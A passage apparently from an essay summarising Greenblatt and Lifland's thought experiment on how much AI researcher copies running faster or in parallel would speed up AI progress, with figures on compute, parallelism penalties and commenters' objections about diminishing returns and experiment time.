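The copies' 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so they think at most 17 times as fast as people, or about 220 tokens per second, which is roughly four times the standard speed. If the stipulated compute requirement holds for standard copies and η is 0.76, each fast token takes 2.9 times the compute, and the company can run only 68,000 fast copies. Effective labor is then 117 times NormalCorp's instead of 162 times. If the 20-fold speedup follows a power law in labor, it falls to about 17-fold.

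A company able to pick would still choose speed, since 820,000 copies at standard speed would give only 60 times NormalCorp's labor. This depends on λ falling to 0.3 above 4,000 workers. If λ stayed at 0.7, standard copies would provide about 40 percent more labor than fast ones. Greenblatt and Lifland also allow that if longer thinking greatly improves results, the company might run fewer researchers who are much better than any human.

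Several commenters doubted that so much parallel work would be productive. One thought 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that the difficulty of managing them and combining their results would grow faster than their number. This commenter found a 10-fold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one. Greenblatt replied that most of the gain comes from speed if λ is 0.4, about the harshest penalty he had heard of. Jonathan Mann, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, expected strong diminishing returns because discovery often requires overcoming conceptual obstacles that are hard to work on in parallel. His objection applies to running more copies but not necessarily to running faster ones.

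Others questioned whether the comparison with SlowCorp is fair. One commenter argued that SlowCorp, with 625,000 H100s per researcher, would fail because current methods suit a very different ratio of people to chips. A company that had always worked with so few people would have automated much more of its experimentation. If so, the comparison exaggerates how much extra researchers would add.

The most useful objection for choosing how fast to run AI researchers concerns experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore that AutomatedCorp could let a training run take years. A real company whose researchers think 50 times faster would have to finish the same run in a fiftieth of the time on 50 times as many chips. One commenter doubted that this works even for a factor of ten, and proposed a different SlowCorp, whose 800 researchers have the same 50 years and 200,000 H100s as AutomatedCorp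 but work only one four-hour session a year. The commenter expected this company to achieve a lot more than the original SlowCorp, although its staff think for about as long. If that is right, much of SlowCorp's disadvantage comes from rushed experiments rather than too little time to think, and thinking 50 times faster would help less than the comparison suggests.
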